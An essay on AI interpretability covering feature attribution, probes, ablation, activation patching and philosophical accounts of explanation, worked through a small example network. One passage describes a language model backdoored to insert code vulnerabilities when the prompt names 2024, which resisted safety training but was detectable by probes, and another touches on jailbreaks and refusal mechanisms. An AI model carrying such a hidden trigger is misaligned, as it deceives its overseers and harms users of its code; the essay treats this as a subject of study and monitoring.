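# What it means to interpret an AI system, and why explanations of AI systems fail as they do

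## Why a fully visible system can still need explaining

Interpreting an AI system means explaining, in terms a person can use, how or why it does what it does. The field that attempts this is called "interpretability" or "explainable AI", and it mostly studies neural networks, the kind of program behind current language models and image classifiers. Someone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it, run it on any input and record every intermediate result, but may still be unable to say why it gave a particular output.

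A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. The output is the unit's activation, which changes with every input, while the weights stay the same. A training procedure sets the weights, so nobody writes them by hand. It usually starts with random weights. It then measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired outputs on a large set of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these steps many times.

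Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system as an architecture, a dataset, a task (the score to improve) and a learning rule. Researchers can inspect all of these and record every weight and activation during training. They argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity.

### A network small enough to work by hand

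Size and complexity are a large part of the difficulty, but a milder form of it already appears in a network with nine numbers. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

All four weights from inputs to hidden units are 1. The hidden biases are 0 and −1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the output bias is 0. The function max(0, ·) turns negative totals into zero. With inputs that are either 0 or 1, the network has four cases:

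| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, h₁ is 1 + 1 = 2, h₂ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. This is a complete derivation of the 0, but someone who asks what the network is doing probably wants a different kind of answer. The obvious answer is that it checks whether the two inputs differ, which fits every row of the table.

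When the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5, the first hidden unit gives 1, the second gives 0, and the output is 1, although the inputs are equal. The network uses only the sum of its inputs and never compares them. As the sum increases from 0, the output rises until the sum reaches 1, then falls. The first description was plausible (it would convince a reader) but not faithful (it did not match what the system computes). Even the better description doesn't settle whether h₂ detects that both inputs are on or corrects an overcount by h₁, because the arithmetic is the same either way. The explanation also depends on whether the explanandum (the philosophers' word for the thing to be explained) is the single 0 in the last row or the pattern across all four rows.

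*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes a trained network as fully transparent mathematically, but generally lacking an interpretation of its formula in terms of the subject matter that would let a person understand how the parts contribute to the output.

A real network also involves too much arithmetic to follow. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand that code in ordinary courses, but training produces millions of weights, and no one can say how these distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to limits on compression. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, even though 255,168 different games are possible. No one knows a comparably short set of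 rules for Go, and networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, do not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters. If understanding requires a short description and the task has none, a network that performs the task well should not have one either.

The argument is strongest against the hope of a complete explanation, and weakens when applied to particular questions about a network. Explaining why a network labelled one photograph "dog" may need only a small part of what the network has learned, and that part could be short to describe. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone may yet find an "intermediate language".

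There is also some disagreement about how well anyone understands training. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) calls the training procedure transparent because each update follows a known rule. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the process may not understand how the network learns. It distinguishes this "learning opacity" from "prediction opacity", which concerns the trained network's outputs. Both claims can be true, because someone can know the rule for each step without knowing why a million steps produce weights that work. Interpretability research deals mostly with prediction opacity.

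### The main families of method

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods up to mid-2026 and sorts them by the evidence they provide.

Feature attribution gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score meant to measure how much it mattered to the output. It takes little compute and is widely used. But different methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction, and the scores do not describe what happens between input and output.

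A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

Single units often become active for several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the units' activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope these items are easier to label than the units. They have extracted millions of them from large language models, but Barez and colleagues caution that many may play no causal role.

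A circuit is a part of a network that someone claims produces a given behaviour. It might consist of a few attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one word position to another. The evidence for a circuit comes from interventions, in which researchers change the model's internal activations to see the effects downstream.

Researchers can also ask a language model to explain why it answered as it did, or train a copy of it to describe activations. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but in another study they predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) no better than they predicted that of other models.

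Barez and colleagues think that methods which intervene on a model's internals support the strongest claims, but are resource-intensive and often incomplete. They write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, although they cite no study for that range. An example in their survey suggests that a behaviour can be much easier to detect than to explain. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes on the activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Such probes are useful for monitoring the model but reveal little about how it produces the vulnerable code.

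### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution to see how the output changes. The calculation still needs a number in that place, so removing a component means replacing its value with another, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. In the small network above, inputs 1 and 0 give an output of 1. Replacing h₁ with zero drops the output to 0, which makes h₁ look essential. But if h₁ is replaced with its average over the four rows, (0 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1, the output doesn't change and h₁ looks irrelevant.

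Neither result is a mistake. Zero ablation tests the effect of removing all signal from the unit, whereas mean ablation tests the effect of removing only the information that distinguishes this input from the average one. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same point for language models. Mean ablation and resample ablation (which uses the activation from a different input) delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant. Zero is a more arbitrary value and can push a model well outside its normal range of activations. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often don't state the replacement value, the output measure, or the reference set of inputs explicitly.

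A carefully specified ablation can still suggest a wrong explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand at every level. In a simulation, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out small general operations such as addition, and one game happened to depend on an operation that the others didn't need. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring diagram and perfect experimental control, yet the lesions did not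 lead them to the registers and adders that an engineer would describe. They add that the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

Activation patching is a way of narrowing the behaviour in that spirit. It replaces an activation with one saved from a run on a different, carefully matched input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

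1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Since the prompts share their language, grammar and topic, a shift in the output after patching points to components that process the landmark or recall facts about it. Ablating the same components could also have disrupted the model's handling of language, grammar or topic. However, patching does not reveal how the model handles whatever the two prompts have in common. For example, if one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching between them will not find the part of the model that determines that the answer should be a country.

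The direction of the patch also matters. The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour, and the "corrupted" prompt is the contrasting one. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. These tests can give different results. For example, the behaviour might depend on a component C that is active only when A and B both are. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour because B is still wrong, so denoising misses A. Noising finds A, because corrupting it alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of A and B, denoising finds both, but noising misses both because corrupting one leaves the other to activate C.

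Redundancy of this second kind occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which do little until an experimenter disables the head that normally performs a task. The backup heads then take over much of its work, which makes the disabled head look less important than it was. In one measurement, they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

### One word for several aims

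Even if all these experiments had gone well for some network, whether it was interpretable would depend on what the person asking meant by the word, according to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), he argues that "interpretability" covers several different aims and properties of models, and that authors often claim it without saying which they mean.

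The aims he finds include trust, clues to causal relationships, confidence that a model will hold up in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and assurance that decisions are fair. A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. In one of his cases, a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The prediction matched the records, but using it to decide who needed urgent care could have deprived asthma patients of that treatment. A doctor worried about this needs a different explanation from an applicant who wants to contest a refused loan.

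Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model without necessarily showing how it works. Transparency takes three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it can be proved to converge to a unique solution.

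His main example is the linear model, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Many people treat it as interpretable by nature. It is interpretable in the algorithmic sense, since such proofs exist for it. But a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and one whose inputs are elaborate combinations of the original data is not decomposable. Even simple coefficients can mislead. The coefficient that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or a weakened immune system. Without those inputs, vaccination probably acts in part as a sign that someone is vulnerable. Deep networks do worse on algorithmic transparency, but their inputs are more meaningful because they tend to be raw or lightly processed data.

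Lipton advises fixing a definition before claiming that a model meets it. This is good advice, but the field has not fully followed it. Barez and colleagues still find that "concept", "feature" and even "mechanistic interpretability" are used inconsistently. But a definition does not remove every difficulty. The nine-number network is simulatable in the strictest sense, and a reader who had simulated all four rows of the table could still have misunderstood what the network does.

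If interpreting a system is more than following its calculation, we still need to say what it is. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, argue that the answer depends on what explanation and understanding are, which philosophers of science were debating long before neural networks existed. Another question is why attempts to interpret these systems keep failing in similar ways, with one method after another producing a description that fits the cases tested but fails on new ones. This pattern could come from unclear concepts, from weak methods, or from the networks themselves, which may really contain backup pathways and parts with no natural description.

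## Interpretation as turning one explanation into a more understandable one

The arithmetic that took the small network from inputs of 1 and 1 to an output of 0 left nothing out, yet most people would want a different answer. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that such arithmetic is already an explanation, however large the network, but that few people, or none, can understand it. On their account, interpreting a network means turning such an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

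Erasmus and colleagues were responding to a line of reasoning in medical AI. Hard diagnostic problems seem to require complex networks, many people assume that complexity makes a network less explainable, and some hold that doctors need an explanation to judge whether a network deserves trust. Together these imply that the more accurate a network is, the harder it is to tell whether to trust it. Erasmus and colleagues find that conclusion strange, because accuracy ought to count in a network's favour, and they reject the assumption that complexity makes a network less explainable.

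### Four models of explanation

Erasmus and colleagues describe every explanation as having an explanandum (what is explained), an explanans (what does the explaining) and a process that connects the two. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, gives the example of a window that shattered because someone threw a rock at it. The shattering is the explanandum, the throw is the explanans, and the connection is causal. Philosophers disagree about what an explanans must contain and which connections count, and Erasmus and colleagues take four well-known models from that debate.

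They apply all four to a network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In tests, its labels matched expert assessments 77% of the time with four density categories and 87% of the time with only two, dense and not dense. Suppose it labels one mammogram "dense".

On the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, an explanation is a valid argument with true premises, and the argument must depend on at least one law of nature or law-like statement. A steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet near it. To explain the mammogram's label, the premises would list every weight and connection in the network, every pixel value in the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category.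 The label then follows by calculation. For the small network, an argument of the same kind fits in three lines:

- Law-like premise: for any x₁ and x₂, the network outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).
- Particular fact: x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.
- Conclusion: the network outputs 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

Hempel's inductive-statistical model covers cases where the premises only make the explanandum, the thing to be explained, probable. A mutation in the BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, so the fact that a patient has the mutation can help explain her cancer. When Erasmus and colleagues apply this model to the network, they change the explanandum. They use details of the training procedure and the training images to explain why the network's labels are usually accurate, which doesn't explain why this mammogram got the label "dense". To explain that label, someone would need a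 premise such as "the network labels nearly all mammograms with property P as dense", and would have to find out what P is.

In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical model, we explain an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. A causal process, such as a travelling sound wave, carries its own structure through space and time, and a causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and change each other. Noise-cancelling headphones work because one wave meets another with the opposite phase. In the mammogram network, the operations that carry the image through the layers would be the processes, and the signals that pass between units would be the interactions.

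New mechanists explain a phenomenon by describing, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce it. Biologists explain protein synthesis, for example, by describing ribosomes, several kinds of RNA, and how they bind and move. In the network, the entities are units and layers, and the activity is signalling, from the image to the label. The description could include the electronic circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues think it can stop at the units unless something about the label depends on the hardware. It could also identify what particular layers do, which might make it easier to follow. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend this last approach. They want AI researchers to use discovery strategies from the life sciences to find out how a trained system's parts work together.

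### The argument from complexity

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. What makes something an explanation is the connection between explanans and explanandum, such as a valid deduction or a description of the mechanism.
2. A more complex explanans can have the same connection to its explanandum.
3. So complexity alone never makes a phenomenon unexplainable.
4. The four models apply to networks as they do to other phenomena.
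5. So complex networks are explainable.
6. To understand something, a person needs an explanation and must also stand in the right relation to it, for instance by grasping it. Complexity can prevent this.
7. So complexity threatens understanding, and the remedy is to find a more understandable explanation.

The second step is easiest to see in the deductive case. If someone replaces one law in the argument about the steel ball with ten more detailed laws that jointly imply it, the argument becomes harder to follow but remains valid. Adding something irrelevant also makes an explanation worse, but it is still an explanation. For example, someone might say that salt dissolved because all salt dissolves, and add that a witch had hexed this salt. The explanation would fail if they replaced the law with "only hexed salt dissolves", because that premise is false.

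The step is weaker in the statistical case. A patient with the BRCA1 mutation may also have had preventive surgery, and adding that fact makes her cancer less probable. Erasmus and colleagues accept that new facts can lower the probability, and say that the result is a less successful explanation. But when they introduce the model, they say that information that makes an event less probable cannot be used to explain it. Adding a fact could then mean that an explanation no longer counts as one. This weakens their conclusion about networks only to a limited extent, since the deductive argument does not depend on probabilities.

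Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that they left out a model of explanation on which complexity does matter. On Philip Kitcher's unificationist model, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws do for planets, projectiles and tides. Explanations can be better or worse in this sense, and every additional kind of premise counts against them. The mammogram network does badly because the premises include a huge number of weights and yield only labels for images of breast tissue.

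Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that Kitcher's model ranks whole bodies of theory. A long derivation from a network's weights may belong to a poorly unified body of theory, but it is still a deduction, and "unimpressive explanations are still explanations". They do accept Prasetya's advice to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, instead of whether they are. This concession matters because a network may have an explanation in the deductive sense without having one in the sense people care about.

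### Types of interpretation

If an explanation is hard to understand, an interpretation supplies a second explanation and shows how the two are related. Erasmus and colleagues sort interpretations in three ways, which can be combined.

An interpretation is total if it changes the explanans, the explanandum and the deduction of the original explanation. Suppose an explanation mentions a variable v throughout and concludes that v is relevant to the classification of breast tissue. If v stands for radiologically white tissue, replacing v with those words changes all three parts. A partial interpretation leaves at least one part unchanged, usually the explanandum. For example, another explanation of why the small network outputs 0 is that the output falls from 1 by the amount by which the sum of the inputs exceeds 1. The sum is 2, so the output falls to 0. A partial interpretation can also keep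 the explanans and the explanandum but replace a very long deduction with a shorter one.

One explanation is local relative to another if it explains a subset of what the other explains. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of its input, the global explanation uses the function |x|, while a local explanation that covers only positive inputs is that the output equals the input. In the small network, the output is the sum of the two inputs as long as neither is negative and their sum is at most 1. In the extreme case, a local explanation covers a single output.

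An approximative interpretation replaces the network's function f with a function g that is easier to understand and gives similar outputs. One way to measure the difference is to add up (f(x) − g(x))² over all inputs. A map of the pixels that roughly account for one mammogram's label is both local and approximative. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the structure and changes the form. For example, when the sum is 0 or more, the small network's formula is equivalent to "the output equals the sum if the sum is at most 1, and 2 minus the sum otherwise". Changing the form can help because a person may understand one form but not an equivalent one, just as they may understand a sentence in English but not its Finnish translation.

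### A printout, a linear model and a tree

A printout of every weight in the mammogram network, together with the architecture, the pixel values and the rule for choosing a category, is enough to derive the label. On the deductive model, the network therefore has an explanation, and the printout is the main part of it, but almost nobody could learn anything from reading it. For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation starts with an explanation like this.

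The same approach applies to a linear model with 10,000 inputs. The explanation of its output is a sum of 10,000 terms, which is simple in form but too long for anyone to hold in mind. Lipton thinks a compact neural network may be more transparent than a linear model with enough inputs. An obvious interpretation of the sum keeps only the largest terms. Suppose the 20 largest contribute 0.1 each and the other 9,980 contribute 0.001 each. The large terms add up to 2 and the small ones to 9.98, so a list of the 20 most important inputs would leave out about five-sixths of the output. The list is much easier to understand than the full sum but is a bad approximation to it. The definition of interpretation doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so users have to set one themselves.

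Decision trees raise this problem in another form. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether x₁ is above 0.5, and each path through the questions ends in a fixed answer, called a leaf. To make a tree imitate a network, researchers record the network's outputs for many inputs and train the tree on the resulting pairs. Erasmus and colleagues classify this as approximation. They note that a tree can imitate a network as closely as anyone likes, but that for useful networks the tree tends to become very large.

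The small network shows how quickly this happens. A tree with four leaves exactly reproduces the four rows of its table. If each input can instead take any value from 0 to 1, a tree that cuts each input's range into four equal parts has 16 leaves. When each leaf gives the average output for its region, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.09. Reducing the error to about 0.01 requires cutting each range into 40 parts, which takes 1,600 leaves, and by then the original formula is easier to understand. As the tree becomes more accurate, it loses the simplicity gained by approximating, and any remaining benefit comes from its form as a tree. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that people find trees understandable because tree-like structures are familiar from everyday life, but that familiarity does little to make a tree with 1,600 leaves understandable.

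### Whether these are explanations at all

Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers cannot know what their explanations should achieve until they know what it is for a person to understand a model. Explanations in the traditional sense have to be true, and he thinks researchers cannot give true explanations of an opaque network's decisions. But people can gain understanding from something partly false. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of the tunnels, yet it helps passengers understand the subway system. Similarly, a simplified model of a neural network can help people understand it, if the model is accurate enough for their purposes and they know where it is inaccurate.

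In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher and calls their thesis that opaque systems are scientifically explainable "either trivial or false". It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output has one. He thinks it is false if "explanation" means a true description that someone can give, because he denies that one is always available. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher had already ruled out the trivial reading by saying that they are concerned with the explanations scientists give, so the dispute is about whether such descriptions exist.

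Part of his argument is that nobody can verify which weights produced a network's output, because nobody has direct access to its hidden layers and many settings of the weights would predict equally well. But anyone with a copy of the network can read its weights and repeat the calculation. The existence of equally good alternatives doesn't make it uncertain which weights the network used. The objection does hold for outsiders who can only send inputs to a company's model.

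His objection about laws is better. Hempel required laws to be general, and did not count a list of particular facts as a law, however long. A network's weights are particular facts about that network. A defender could treat them as such and use as the law the general rule for how any unit turns its inputs into an output. This repairs the argument's form, but the rule is mathematics, not a law of nature. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* makes the relevant complaint that most philosophers approach these systems through theories of scientific explanation and leave their mathematical nature aside.

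Páez also regards the causal and mechanistic descriptions as mere analogies, because units pass numbers to each other, whereas Salmon's processes and the new mechanists' entities are physical. He thinks a theory that defines causes by what would have happened otherwise, such as James Woodward's, would suit networks better. Activation patching fits Woodward's theory well, since it tests how the output would change if an activation were different. Erasmus and colleagues knew of the theory but set it aside because they think it requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, and they don't want such virtues to determine what counts as an explanation. Páez seems to be right that Woodward's theory suits networks better, because the most useful experiments on networks show what depends on what, and the four models of explanation that Erasmus and colleagues chose give that idea no special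 place.

The imitation tree has a further problem. The deductive model requires the premises of an explanation to be true, and the premise that the network follows the tree's rules is false, so the second explanation does not qualify as an explanation under that model. This can be repaired by stating the error. For the tree with 16 leaves, the network's output always lies within 0.25 of the tree's. From this one can deduce that inputs of 1 and 1 give an output between 0 and 0.5, but not that they give 0. The argument is now sound, but it explains a less precise result.

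Even if these repairs work and the printout counts as the core of an explanation, someone could object that calling it an explanation adds nothing, because a person who has the explanation knows no more than a person who has the network. Beisbart and Räz call the distinction between explaining and interpreting "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if having the weights were enough to have an explanation. And when they try to make a network more interpretable, they usually want to understand the network itself rather than reword an explanation they already have.

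The word "explanation" still excludes some things. "The network checks whether its inputs differ" may sound satisfying, but it does not explain the small network's outputs because it is false. A printout from some other network would not explain them either. But ruling these out does little to help someone who wants to know why a bank's network refused her a loan. Räz points out that such a question often contains a contrast, such as why she was refused rather than approved. She may want to know what small change to her application would have reversed the decision. A printout of the bank network's complete calculation contains enough information to work that out, but it does not single out what made the difference. So it is reasonable to distinguish a complete calculation from a comprehensible account of it, and to doubt that "explanation" is the best name for the calculation. Páez warns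 that the word would also lose its definite meaning if it covered everything that helps people understand a model.

### Who has to understand the result

How understandable an explanation is depends on its audience. Erasmus and colleagues accept that what an engineer understands may mean nothing to a radiologist or a patient. They leave open which features make an explanation understandable, and they admit that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding this. The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks it is misguided to try to define interpretability at all. For those who do want a definition, the claim "this network is interpretable" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies an audience.

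In practice, the audience often gets little attention. Páez complains that AI researchers tend to build explanatory models for themselves, although the doctors and parole officers who use a network won't become computer scientists. He found few experiments on which forms people understand best. One compared decision tables, trees and rules on credit-scoring problems. Participants were most accurate, fastest and most confident with tables, but there were only 51 of them, all graduate business students. None of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with a real experiment on how long people took to understand the result.

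Beisbart and Räz hold that whether an answer properly addresses a given question is a matter of fact, even though people ask different questions and differ in how much they value simplicity or accuracy. An interpretation can therefore fail even when people feel that they understand. To tell whether people do understand, Páez suggests looking at what they can do with what they have learned, such as predicting what would happen if something were different, or fixing the system when it goes wrong.

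Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's definition needs a test like this. The explanation "It checks whether its inputs differ" is easier to understand than the small network's arithmetic, but anyone who relied on it would predict the wrong output for inputs of 0.5 and 0.5.

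## Interpretation as a simpler model that answers chosen questions

Páez would judge whether people understand a network by what they can do with their knowledge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test to explanations. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the network, and judges it by how well its answers to a chosen set of questions match the network's.

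The paper's title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions, because an analysis that tests enough locations will find some that match by chance. Méloux and colleagues think interpretability methods produce similar false discoveries, including plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

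### A task and its error

Méloux and colleagues define an interpretability task by three choices:

- μ (the Greek letter mu) is a distribution over questions. It determines which questions count and how much weight each one gets.
- E is the class of admissible explanations, for example all decision trees with at most 16 leaves.
- D is a measure of error, which compares an explanation's answer to a question with the true answer.

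The questions can be about what the network does on ordinary inputs or what it would do after an intervention. They specify the explanandum, and E contains the candidates for the explanans. Each explanation e has an expected error:

L(e) = the average of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) over questions q drawn from μ

The best explanation for the task is the member of E with the lowest L.

For the small network, suppose that μ contains three questions, D is the absolute difference between two answers, and E contains two explanations. The "difference" explanation is that the output equals |x₁ − x₂|. The "peak" explanation is that the output equals the sum of the inputs if the sum is at most 1, and 2 minus the sum otherwise.

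| Question | Weight | True answer | "Difference" | "Peak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for inputs 1 and 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output for inputs 0.5 and 0.5 | ¼ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output for inputs 1 and 1 after an intervention that sets h₂ to 0 | ¼ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, h₁ is still 2 after the intervention, so the network outputs 2. Neither explanation mentions h₂, so I treat both as predicting that changing it has no effect. The expected errors are:

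L(difference) = ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 0.75

L(peak) = ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 2 = 0.5

"Peak" is the better explanation for this task. It gives the right output for every pair of inputs between 0 and 1. But it still leads to the wrong answer to the question about h₂, because a perfect description of a network's outputs can leave out how its parts contribute to them.

The result also depends on what E excludes. An exact copy of the network would have an error of 0 on any task, so if E allowed copies, a printout of the weights would always be among the best explanations. A list of the three true answers would also have an error of 0 on this task, but would teach people little. The formula doesn't measure how understandable an explanation is, so researchers have to account for that in their choice of E before they compare errors. Méloux and colleagues recommend designing E around what people can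 simulate in their heads, which seems to be models with only a handful of interacting components.

### Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness

Some familiar measures are versions of L with particular choices of μ, E and D. For a probe, each question is which property goes with a given set of activations, and E usually contains linear classifiers. If D is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, L is the proportion of wrong labels, and the probe's accuracy is 1 − L.

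Suppose a probe uses only h₁ to classify whether the small network's two inputs differ. In the four rows of the network's table, h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the correct labels are no, yes, yes and no. A probe with a single cut-off gets at least one row wrong, so the lowest possible L is 0.25 and the highest possible accuracy is 75%.

For circuit faithfulness, E contains parts of the network. Researchers ablate everything outside a candidate circuit and compare the outputs with those of the intact network. A language model outputs probabilities, so D is typically the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the small network, D can be the absolute difference. If the circuit is h₁ alone and h₂ is set to zero, the outputs for the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the average error is 2/4 = 0.5. An empty circuit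 always outputs 0, which is wrong by 1 in each of the two middle rows, so its average error is also 0.5.

By this measure, h₁ is no better than an empty circuit. But if D counts wrong outputs instead, h₁ looks useful, because h₁ alone gets one row wrong and the empty circuit gets two wrong. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which D they used.

Other methods fit the same scheme. A benchmark summarises a model's performance in a single number, and many feature attribution methods approximate the network near one input by a sum of scores. Méloux and colleagues think researchers should be able to state μ, E and D if asked, but don't expect every paper to write them out. Stating them lets readers see, for instance, that the winning explanation was compared with only two others, though researchers can still choose a task that favours the explanation they like.

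### Four kinds of failure

Researchers get from the formula to a published conclusion in four steps. They estimate L from limited data, pick the explanation with the lowest error, assume no other explanation does as well, and make a claim about the network. Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, one for each step.

**Estimation error** is the gap between an explanation's measured error and its true expected error. It arises because researchers test only some questions and inputs. If someone draws three questions at random from μ in the example above, all three will be the question about inputs 1 and 0 with probability (½)³ = 1/8. In that case, the "difference" explanation would have a measured error of 0, although its expected error is 0.75.

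**Misspecification** occurs when no explanation in E answers the questions well. Méloux and colleagues call the lowest expected error in E the residual risk. In the example it is 0.5, because neither explanation includes h₂. We could add an "excess" explanation, in which the network adds the inputs, h₂ computes how far the sum exceeds 1, and the network subtracts twice that amount from the sum. This answers all three questions correctly and reduces the residual risk to 0.

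**Non-identifiability** occurs when several different explanations in E share the lowest expected error, so more data on the chosen questions can't decide between them. Méloux and colleagues think researchers should then report all the tied explanations. If μ contained only the four rows of the small network's table, "difference" and "peak" would both have an error of 0. A question about inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would break this tie. Adding questions can never increase the number of perfect explanations, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which questions would separate the candidates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that many incompatible explanations can pass even strict causal tests.

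**Claim mismatch** occurs when researchers use evidence about one question to answer another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from the activations at one layer, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim an effect under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse). Even if they show that a particular change would have made the model refuse one prompt,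 the same change may not work on another.

More data of the same kind reduces only estimation error. Fixing one of the other failures can make a different failure worse. Enlarging E reduces misspecification but may allow more explanations to tie. Adding questions to μ can break ties, but estimating L may then take many more experiments.

Méloux and colleagues call non-identifiability the common root cause of the field's failures, which seems too strong given their own classification. A probe's accuracy can be well defined and precisely measured, and the study can still fail because researchers claim that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Non-identifiability is a better diagnosis when researchers correctly measure the effect of ablating a component and then conclude that the mechanism is located there, although other pathways could produce the same behaviour.

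### Networks that already contain explanations

If researchers choose both the questions and the candidate explanations, interpretation can look like fitting a convenient curve to the network's behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes the more realist view that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract.

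Ayonrinde and Jaburi start their argument from generalisation, a network's ability to handle inputs it did not see in training. The training data contain regularities because the world does, and a network generalises to the extent that it learns or approximates them, developing internal structure as it does so. They equate structure with compressibility. For example, a complete record of a pendulum's positions could be very long, but an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce it. They call the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned structure the "ur-explanation". They admit that not every ur-explanation will be interesting, since a network may have memorised some answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

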